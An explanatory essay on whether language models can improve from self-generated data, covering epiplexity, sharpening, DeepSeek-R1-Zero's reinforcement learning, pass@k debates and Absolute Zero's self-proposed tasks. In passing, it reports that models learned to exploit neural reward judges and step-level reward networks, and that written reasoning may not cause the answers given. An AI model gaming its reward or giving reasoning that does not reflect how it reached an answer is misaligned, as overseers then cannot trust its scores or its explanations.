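A Go program that starts with random moves and ends up beating professionals has clearly learned something. Yet there is an argument that no system can learn anything new from data it makes itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, raise it as a puzzle about language models that train on their own answers. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

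1. A model computes its outputs from what it already holds, plus some random numbers.
2. Computation can't add information.
3. Training on the outputs can teach the model only the information they contain.
4. Therefore, a model that trains on its own outputs can't learn anything new.

The claim about computation rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let W be some unknown quantity, X some data about it, and Y the result of any calculation on X. Then

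I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If W is the temperature outside and X is the reading on a faulty thermometer, no calculation on the reading can make it a better guide to the temperature.

The theorem is correct, but its definition of information treats everything that follows from X as already known. A learner with limited time doesn't know all of those consequences, so it can learn by working them out. "Computation can't add information" is therefore true only under the theorem's definition, while the conclusion depends on a sense of information that includes this kind of learning.

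The opening premise also fails for AlphaZero, because the rules of the game determine who wins, and those rules are outside the network. But the puzzle remains, because the rules of Go fit on a page, and it is hard to see how they could contain everything AlphaZero learned.

### What the rules of Nim leave out

For example, a simple version of Nim has two heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

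Working backwards from finished positions, which is impractical for chess, is easy here when the heaps are small. A player who faces two empty heaps has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. A player who faces one heap takes all of it and wins. With one counter in each heap, the only option is to leave a single counter for the opponent, so the player to move loses. Continuing in this way gives the following results for the player about to move:

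| Counters in each heap | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | lost | won | won | won |
| **1** | won | lost | won | won |
| **2** | won | won | lost | won |
| **3** | won | won | won | lost |

The player to move loses exactly when the heaps are equal, because the opponent can copy every move in the other heap. With heaps of 1,000,000 and 999,998, the winning move is to take two counters from the larger heap. Working backwards from the end of the game to that position would mean labelling about a trillion other positions.

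With three heaps, the pattern is much harder to guess from the rules. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move loses if every column contains an even number of ones. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number, and taking two counters from the heap of 3 makes it even.

These patterns let an ordinary player play perfectly instead of guessing, although someone who could do any calculation instantly would learn nothing from them. A program could discover them by playing small games against itself, then use them in games far too large to calculate. Mathematics is similar, since every provable theorem follows from the axioms, but finding the proof may take centuries.

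### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that depends on how much computation the learner can do. Take some data X and a time limit T, and consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is an average. The second term is the number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The *epiplexity* of the data is the length of the best program, |P*|, and the *time-bounded entropy* is the remaining unpredictability, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]. Epiplexity therefore measures structure, and entropy measures what looks random to this learner. A long series of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that alternates between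 0 and 1 has very little of either.

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the networks learned quickly, so there was little of either kind of information. Under rule 30, they made no progress, and the data looked purely random. Under rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computation, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and took the same computation to run, but only rule 54 produced a lot of structure to learn. So generating more data doesn't guarantee that there will be more to learn.

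In a further test on rule 54, some networks wrote out intermediate states before predicting the final one. Above a certain amount of computation, the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned to run the rule step by step. Networks with too little computation to do this had to learn a larger collection of approximate patterns.

Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. A short program could play chess perfectly by working backwards, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero's network plays well in a reasonable time, but it has tens of millions of parameters, while the rules of chess take up only a few hundred bytes. They attribute the extra information to the computation done in self-play. Perfect play in Nim has low epiplexity because there is a short, fast method for it, but nobody knows of such a method for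 chess.

The account of AlphaZero is an argument, not a measurement, and counting parameters probably overstates how much the network learned. The mathematical results are also weaker than the general claim. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the epiplexity of some data grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the data's size. The evidence that simple rules can produce a great deal of structure comes mainly from experiments like the one with rule 54. High epiplexity also doesn't mean that the structure is useful for any particular task.

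### When a model judges its own answers

Unlike AlphaZero, some language models train on their own judgements of their answers, with nothing outside the model to correct them. Huang and colleagues explain that this can still help because a model may hold knowledge that its usual way of answering doesn't bring out, and training can make that knowledge easier to reach. They call this *sharpening*.

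Suppose a model starts a problem with algebra 60% of the time and with a diagram 40% of the time. Algebra leads to three different responses, each with an overall probability of 20%, while the diagram always leads to a fourth. The diagram's response is the most likely overall, but a model that always takes the most probable next step will start with algebra and miss it. If the model instead draws ten responses and keeps the one it assigns the highest probability, it will keep the diagram's response 99% of the time. Training on the kept responses makes that response nearly certain.

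If the diagram's answer is right, accuracy rises from 40% to about 99% without any new information. If one of the algebra answers is right instead, accuracy falls from 20% to less than 1%. Sharpening therefore helps only where the model's confidence correlates with correctness, as it often does. When Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 responses per question and keeping the most probable one often gave better accuracy than choosing the most probable next word at each step.

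They also prove a limit. Let π(y|x) be the original model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and let y*(x) be its most likely response. The *coverage coefficient* is

C = E[1/π(y*(x)|x)]

averaged over prompts. It is 2.5 in the example above, and a million if the most likely response turns up once in a million attempts. In the worst case, the number of samples a sharpening method needs grows in proportion to C. Methods that deliberately explore unusual responses can sometimes get by with fewer, but they are still heading for the same response. On this account, improvement stops once the model nearly always gives the answer it already considered most likely. Another round would change nothing, because the most likely answer would be the same.

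Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, make a different prediction, based on how well a model can check answers compared with producing them. Let J(f) be the average score of a model f, and let f_g be the same model after a checker g has filtered its responses. The *generation–verification gap* is

gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

If a model answers 40% of problems correctly, and 55% of the responses it approves are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. The *relative gap* is the gap divided by the room for improvement, which here is 15/60, or a quarter. Training the model to imitate the approved responses should raise its score by about the size of the gap, less any errors in the imitation. Improvement stops when the gap reaches zero, because the model is then as likely to approve a wrong answer as a correct one.

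In the experiments, models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained repeatedly on their own answers to school mathematics problems, keeping only the answers they had approved. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. The models' answers also became less varied. One likely reason is that a model rejects correct answers it rarely gives, and so settles on a wrong one.

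A task that is easy to check in principle still offers no gap if the model can't do the checking. Song and colleagues gave four models from the Qwen-2 family 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. The largest model solved 9%, and filtering its own answers added 17 percentage points. The three smaller models gained essentially nothing. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well be able to check more tasks, but the same definition of the gap applies to them.

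An exact checker gives the largest possible gap because only correct answers pass. With such a checker, a problem is useful unless the model always solves it or never does. AlphaZero's search provided a similar gap that persisted as the network improved, which helps explain why AlphaZero didn't stop improving after three rounds.

### Does self-made data keep getting richer?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply epiplexity to language models that write problems, solve them and judge the solutions. They argue that such a system keeps improving only if each round of data contains more learnable structure than the last, and they propose three conditions for this:

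- Writing and judging problems must be easier than solving them, and what the solver learns must feed back into the other two roles.
- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or more computation per answer.
- The system must seek out information from outside, such as documents, that suits its current level.

Liu and colleagues ran two small experiments with three kinds of programming problem. Deduction asks for a program's output, abduction asks for an input that would produce a given output, and induction asks for the program itself, given examples of inputs and outputs. In one experiment, models of different sizes learned from problems written by three other models. Induction problems contained the most learnable structure. The measured amount of learnable structure rose and then fell as the learner got larger, which they attribute to large models memorising the data.

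In the other experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters trained by self-play for nine rounds:

| Problem type | Solver's reward, first and last round | Proposer's reward, first and last round | Lowest and highest epiplexity (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | −0.30, −0.15 | −0.78, −0.33 | 76, 474 |
| Abduction | 0.15, 0.94 | −0.15, −0.46 | 49, 183 |
| Deduction | −0.04, 0.32 | −0.07, 0.04 | 45, 160 |

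Epiplexity fluctuated even as the solver's rewards increased. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewards alone can't show whether a system is still learning anything worthwhile. They say rewards rose for all three problem types, but the proposer's reward for abduction fell.

The jumps may come more from the measurement than from the data. For induction, epiplexity was about 76,000 bits in five rounds and at least 459,000 in the other four. The method trains a model on the data in several passes and measures epiplexity after the pass that gives the shortest total description, so a change in which pass is selected could produce a large jump.

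Neither experiment tests the three conditions, since no run adds capacity or outside information to see whether progress lasts longer. AlphaZero also gives reason to doubt that the conditions apply everywhere, because it reached superhuman strength with a network of fixed size and no information from outside the game. They may still hold for language models, which usually lack both an exact checker for everything they do and a search that reliably improves on their first answer.

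### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If self-play can produce knowledge, some of it might be new to people. AlphaZero rediscovered much that people already knew. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network learned to represent many human chess concepts during training.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players lacked. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity z that separated them, by finding the simplest v for which

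v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step of the line. Each such direction was a candidate concept.

Two tests then removed more than 98% of the candidate concepts. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. The researchers trained this student on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested whether the training helped on positions it hadn't seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the second test, Schut and colleagues compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

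Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and tried again. All four did better the second time. In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first rank, as part of a plan to regroup on the other side of the board.

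The 2025 journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, presents the study as evidence that machines can teach new ideas to even the best human players. The study had only four players, so it can't show how well the teaching would work for others, and its score measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, not results in later games. The novelty test can't rule out that some player had the same idea in a game outside the sample. Schut and colleagues describe many of the concepts as familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations. Still, AlphaZero trained without human games, so whatever the grandmasters learned from it came from the rules and a great deal of computation.

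### Facts that don't follow from rules

The rules of chess determine the best reply to any opening, but not who won the 1972 world championship. The data-processing inequality applies in full to facts of the second kind. If nothing in a system's data depends on who won, no amount of computation will reveal the winner.

A related limit is that a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise the right answer either. Song and colleagues tested three Qwen-2 models on 3,610 factual questions. The models answered about 14%, 29% and 41% correctly, and having each model filter its own answers improved its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

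Cowsik and colleagues trained a network only on the output of generated programs. They similarly distinguish general patterns, such as copying and repetition, from "contingent information" about a particular dataset. Their network could learn the general patterns without natural text, but not the contingent information. To learn that, a system needs records that somebody has made or a way to observe the world.

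## What does training against a checker add to a pretrained language model?

A language model that trains on its own judgements tends to settle on answers it was already likely to give. An exact checker can instead steer training towards correct answers, as the rules of Go did for AlphaZero. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to solve hard problems this way without a separate stage of training on worked solutions.

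Developers usually trained a model on such solutions before applying reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues skipped that stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it with RLVR on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic.

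### The prompt, the rewards and the update

Every problem came in the same short prompt, which described an assistant that thinks about a question before answering it. The model had to put separate markers around its reasoning and its answer, but the prompt included no instructions on how to reason.

Two equally weighted rules determined the reward. The accuracy rule compared the final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against tests. The format rule checked the markers. According to the fuller preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team didn't use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

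The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of G attempts, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. Each attempt then gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct, leaving the format reward aside. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely.

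| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage. But if all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, however close some attempts came. The same happens if all eight succeed. (Programs usually add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

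Training then adjusts the network to increase

(1/G) Σ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β·KL

averaged over questions. Here ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the updated network, divided by its probability under the network that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. If ε were 0.2, raising the probability of a correct attempt by more than 20% would bring no further benefit. The KL term penalises drift, as in Tülu 3, but DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 and measured drift from a reference model that it replaced with the latest version every 400 steps. Over a long run, the model could therefore move a long way from where it began.

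GRPO uses the group's mean reward where many other algorithms use a value function. This avoids training a second large network, but it doesn't identify which part of an attempt was responsible for the result. If a correct solution includes a mistake and later fixes it, GRPO gives the mistake and the fix the same credit. AlphaGo's early self-play had the same drawback.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts at each question. The total of about 5.3 million attempts took 512 graphics processors a little over eight days. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, estimate that this used 3.75% as much computation as pretraining.

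### Higher scores and longer answers

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Either way, the trained model scored far above the average human competitor.

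The largest gains came on hard problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports results on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while on the hardest level it rose from about 55% to 90%.

The team had used AIME as its main validation test in early development, so the headline score isn't fully independent of their choices. DeepSeek-R1, a later model built with the same methods, solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME and 75% of the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training. But DeepSeek-R1 was also trained on examples that people had edited and on preference ratings, so its results are only indirect evidence about R1-Zero.

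Answers grew longer throughout training, to hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), although no rule rewarded length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The team counted uses of ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end. Part of the increase may be due to the longer answers.

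Guo and colleagues highlight what they call an "aha moment", a sudden rise in the model's use of "wait" when reconsidering a solution. The word was nearly absent early in training and became much more common after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. The higher limit may therefore explain some of the seemingly spontaneous change.

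A model's longer reasoning may not be what produces its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cuts the written reasoning short at different points and measures how much the model's prediction of the answer changes. It also gives the reasoning to a second model to check whether the reasoning points clearly to one answer. The paper concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to ensure that the reasoning affects the model's answer or points clearly to one. One would expect this from GRPO, which rewards reasoning only through the final answer.

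### Why AlphaZero's search didn't carry over

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how DeepSeek also tried to train a language model with Monte Carlo tree search. The team prompted the model to divide its reasoning into marked steps so that the search could branch at each one. A value model trained in advance guided the search towards answers. The team then trained both the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process, much as AlphaZero did.

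The search could improve answers when it started with a good value model, but repeating the cycle didn't produce the steady improvement the team wanted. One problem was the number of possible continuations. A language model typically chooses each token from tens of thousands of options, far more than the legal moves in Go, and may do so thousands of times in one answer. The team limited how many continuations the search could try from each point to keep it manageable, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning.

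The other problem was the value model. A Go position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, but a partial solution is hard to judge because the language model may later notice a mistake and start again. AlphaZero's value function improved along with its policy, and DeepSeek couldn't reproduce that.

The team had similar trouble with rewards for individual steps of reasoning. Steps were hard to define and even harder to judge as correct or incorrect, and the policy could exploit a network trained to judge them. The team doesn't conclude that either method is unworkable. Still, R1-Zero succeeded without the part of AlphaZero that turned each position into a detailed training target, and had to learn instead from whole attempts that happened to succeed.

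### What people still supplied

DeepSeek removed human examples from one stage of training. Most of the other human inputs remained:

| Human input | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | None after pretraining |
| Ratings or answer labels | No ratings, but known answers and software tests |
| Problems | 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming competitions, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic (some of them machine-made) |
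| Rules or checker | Programs that matched answers, ran code and checked format |
| Pretraining text | 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books |
| Design and tuning | The prompt, the reward, the choice of base model, and the change in maximum length |

The mathematics problems all had a short answer that a program could compare with a known one. The team left out proofs because they are hard to check.

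Pretraining was by far the largest input. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics, code and written reasoning, and that some web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model had been trained on many worked solutions, though nobody had selected them to teach it reasoning.

To rule out imitation of earlier reasoning models, the team ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, the model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME and 18.1% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't need text from reasoning models to work, though it may still need a lot of human mathematics.

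The choice of base model also mattered. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Qwen2-Math-7B also improved despite having only 7 billion parameters, probably because its specialised mathematical pretraining made up for its size.

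Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation can unlock that potential. "Unlock" could mean that the training created an ability or that it made an existing one more dependable.

### More ability or more reliability?

One way to separate the two is to give a model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

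1 − (1 − p)^k

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose one model solves each problem on 5% of its attempts, while another always solves the same 60% of problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 10 | 18 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every problem 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.999 |
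| Always solves the same 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The second model is far better on a single attempt. With 18 attempts the two are about equal, and with 128 the first solves nearly every problem. Training that turned the first model into the second would make it more reliable but reduce the range of problems it could solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. (For programming and visual problems, the starting models had already had some instruction tuning.) The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by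 about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

On the 2024 AIME, a base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, steadily declined. Six learning algorithms gave similar results.

GRPO's treatment of failures helps explain the loss. Suppose a model solves a problem by an unusual method once in a hundred attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, all will fail about 85% of the time, so the problem usually gives no signal. Meanwhile, successes on other problems make the model's usual methods more likely, and the rare one may disappear. This loss of variety is known as *entropy collapse*. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's choices more random until its outputs were as varied as the base model's,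 but it still fell short of the base model, so reduced variety is only part of the explanation.

A model can also get a mathematics answer right by luck. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would reach a pass@1,024 of about 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On AIME, the base model produced at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of its six. The programming results support the same conclusion, and guessing is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

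Training on another model's solutions had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, probably because a stronger teacher can demonstrate methods that the student would almost never find by sampling its own answers. GRPO, by contrast, only adjusts the probabilities of what the model already produces.

Self-play on problems that a model writes for itself seems to have a similar limit. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi found the same crossing in two small models, although the losses at large k weren't statistically significant.

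### When training does extend what a model can solve

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would take a model beyond what its base model can do. ProRL (2025) suggests that it can. As Khatri and colleagues describe it, ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. Its developers penalised drift, periodically reset the policy and controlled the loss of variety to keep training stable. The result is a counterexample to the general claim that RLVR can't extend a model's range, but it concerns one very small model, and the mixture of tasks may have mattered as much as the length of training.

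Nobody knows exactly what a base model saw in pretraining, which complicates all these comparisons. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by using artificial reasoning tasks and controlling what the model sees at each stage. In these experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This could reconcile the conflicting results. Training on problems that a model can already solve makes it more reliable, and training on problems far beyond it gives no signal, but training on problems in between can extend what it is able to solve.

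*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build new abilities by making the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which then combine to solve problems that were out of reach. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so its chance of success in 1,000 attempts is less than 4%. If practice on easier problems raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model will solve the hard problem 36% of the time on a single attempt. This is in practice a new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

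*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for arranging training problems into a curriculum. It argues that standard RLVR has no effective way past the base model's limits because the problems that most require new methods produce no reward. The paper counts a model's range as larger only if the model can solve problems it previously failed within the same large number of attempts.

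Much of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow. A program that plays random legal moves has some chance of playing a perfect game of Go, so with unlimited attempts its pass@k would be 1. By that standard, AlphaZero's training added no ability. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem, and point out that their base models found correct solutions within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That is a fair reply for the problems they tested, but not for solutions that a base model would find once in a billion attempts, which matter most for discovering something new.

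### Improvement from random rewards

Some of the gains from RLVR don't depend on the rewards being right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a popular open model for mathematics research, with several kinds of reward. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on a 500-problem version of MATH by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding attempts at random raised it by 21.4 points, and rewarding a particular wrong answer to each problem raised it by 24.1.

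Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so they must have brought out something the model could already do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code, even when it can't run the code, and its answers tend to be more accurate when it reasons this way. Training raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to more than 90%, even with meaningless rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the clipping step in GRPO, which can favour whatever the model already tends to do. Models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, often gained little or nothing from the same rewards.

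A small experiment on a Qwen model can therefore show a large improvement that has little to do with the method under test. Researchers can guard against this by including a run with random rewards and repeating the experiment on an unrelated model. The finding also affects how to read the pass@k results, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments relied mainly on Qwen2.5 models, with one Llama model for comparison. If the Qwen models already have an unusual amount of ability that training can easily bring out, RLVR may look more like a way of improving reliability than it would with other models.

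Rewards can still matter. Correct rewards produced the largest gain in Shao and colleagues' comparison, and a 29-point improvement on a familiar test is much smaller than R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME.

### How gains grow with computation

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time to study how far RLVR can go. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection, averaging over 16 attempts at each. Its accuracy R after an amount of computation C followed an S-shaped curve:

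R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R₀ is the accuracy at the start.
- A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as computation grows.
- C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

For example, take a ceiling of 0.61, which is what they estimated for their best method, and suppose that R₀ is 0.30, C_mid is 2,000 hours and B is 1. Accuracy would then grow like this:

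| Processor-hours | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.455 | 0.548 | 0.592 | 0.605 |

Each row of problems stays the same, and each fourfold increase in computation brings a smaller gain.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. Such forecasts let researchers compare methods without running each one to its limit, which is useful because the method that leads early sometimes has a lower ceiling.

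The ceiling depends partly on how the model is trained. In one comparison, using higher numerical precision in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that wrote the attempts and the software that trained on them had been calculating slightly different probabilities, and the extra precision reduced the mismatch. As with KataGo's plateau, a technical fault caused part of the apparent limit on learning. The same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the researchers had combined it with their other improvements. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling, although they slowed progress at first.

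A larger base model helped more. Llama-4 Scout, which combines 16 expert networks, had a much higher performance ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning computation. Results from small models may therefore not apply to the strongest ones. The evidence that RLVR narrows a model's range comes mostly from open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, ProRL's model had 1.5 billion, and the best-known results on random rewards come from a model with 7 billion. Leading companies train much larger models with far more reinforcement learning. Outsiders usually can't repeat the pass@k comparison on the models behind the mathematical results of 2026, because they don't have access to the versions from before that training.

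More recent work also questions how much a fitted ceiling means. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which accuracy rises by the same amount each time computation doubles:

R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

where b sets the rate of improvement and C_ref is a reference amount of computation. Both formulas fitted the data almost perfectly, even though only the first has a ceiling. The levelling-off appears late in training, beyond the budgets of most researchers. For mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation used for fitting, but they were less reliable for programming and planning. The simpler formula must fail eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a run that stops early gives little indication of when.

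Khatri and colleagues' ceiling also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. More computation meant going through the same 52,000 problems again. As the model improved, there were more problems that it solved on every attempt and could no longer learn from. The researchers got better results by permanently dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time. That leaves a shrinking set of useful problems, along with some that the model never solves and so can't learn from either. Part of the ceiling may therefore come from a shortage of suitable problems, and someone would have to supply new ones at the right level of difficulty to relieve it.

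## Can a language model set its own problems and grade its own answers?

A Go program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, but a language model solving algebra problems has no opponent, so something else has to supply problems of the right difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a fixed collection of about 88,000 problems, and it could learn nothing from those it always or never solved. A model that wrote its own problems would have an unlimited supply, and the problems could get harder as the model improved.

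In most attempts at this, a *proposer* writes problems, a *solver* tries to solve them, and both learn from rewards. A single model can play both roles if it gets different instructions for each. The method needs a way to determine the right answer to a new problem, and a way to stop the proposer from writing problems that are trivial or impossible.

### Problems made from programs

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used computer code to get the answers. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. That output is correct by definition, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. Hiding the program, the input or the output then makes a problem.

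Suppose the proposer writes a program that adds up the even numbers in a list and subtracts the odd ones, with the input [3, 4, 8]. The interpreter returns 9. The program can now give rise to deduction, abduction and induction tasks like those described earlier:

| Task type | What the solver sees | What it must supply | How the interpreter checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and [3, 4, 8] | The output | Compares it with 9 |
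| Abduction | The program and 9 | An input that produces 9 | Runs the program on that input |
| Induction | A few inputs with their outputs, and a short description | A program | Runs it on other inputs |

In the abduction task, the solver might answer [10, 1], which also gives 9 and so counts as correct. In the induction task, a program that only lists the examples the solver has seen fails on the extra inputs.

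The interpreter also screens tasks before they are used in training. Each task's program has to run without an error and return something. It can't use certain packages that might damage the computer. It has to give the same output when run twice, which excludes most programs with random results.

### The proposer's reward

Let s be the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward for a valid task is

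- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1;
- 1 − s otherwise.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at the deduction task above. Six give the correct answer, 9, and two mistakenly add all the numbers and give 15. Then s is 0.75, and the proposer receives a reward of 0.25. Each correct attempt receives 1 and each wrong one −0.5, while an answer in the wrong format would receive −1. The learning algorithm compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task, then updates the one model that plays both roles.

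The task joins a store of past tasks. Next time, the proposer gets a few examples from the store and an instruction to write something different. It might add a rule that reverses the list and doubles every third number. If the solver then succeeds in only one of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875. A program that always returns 0 would earn the proposer nothing, because the solver would never fail. An abduction task would also earn nothing if the program scrambled its input beyond recovery.

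The formula seems to favour tasks that are almost impossible, but the proposer usually gets nothing for those. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the expected reward with eight attempts is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The expected reward is highest, at 0.65, when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, all eight attempts usually fail, and the expected reward is 0.07.

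### Comparison with human problems

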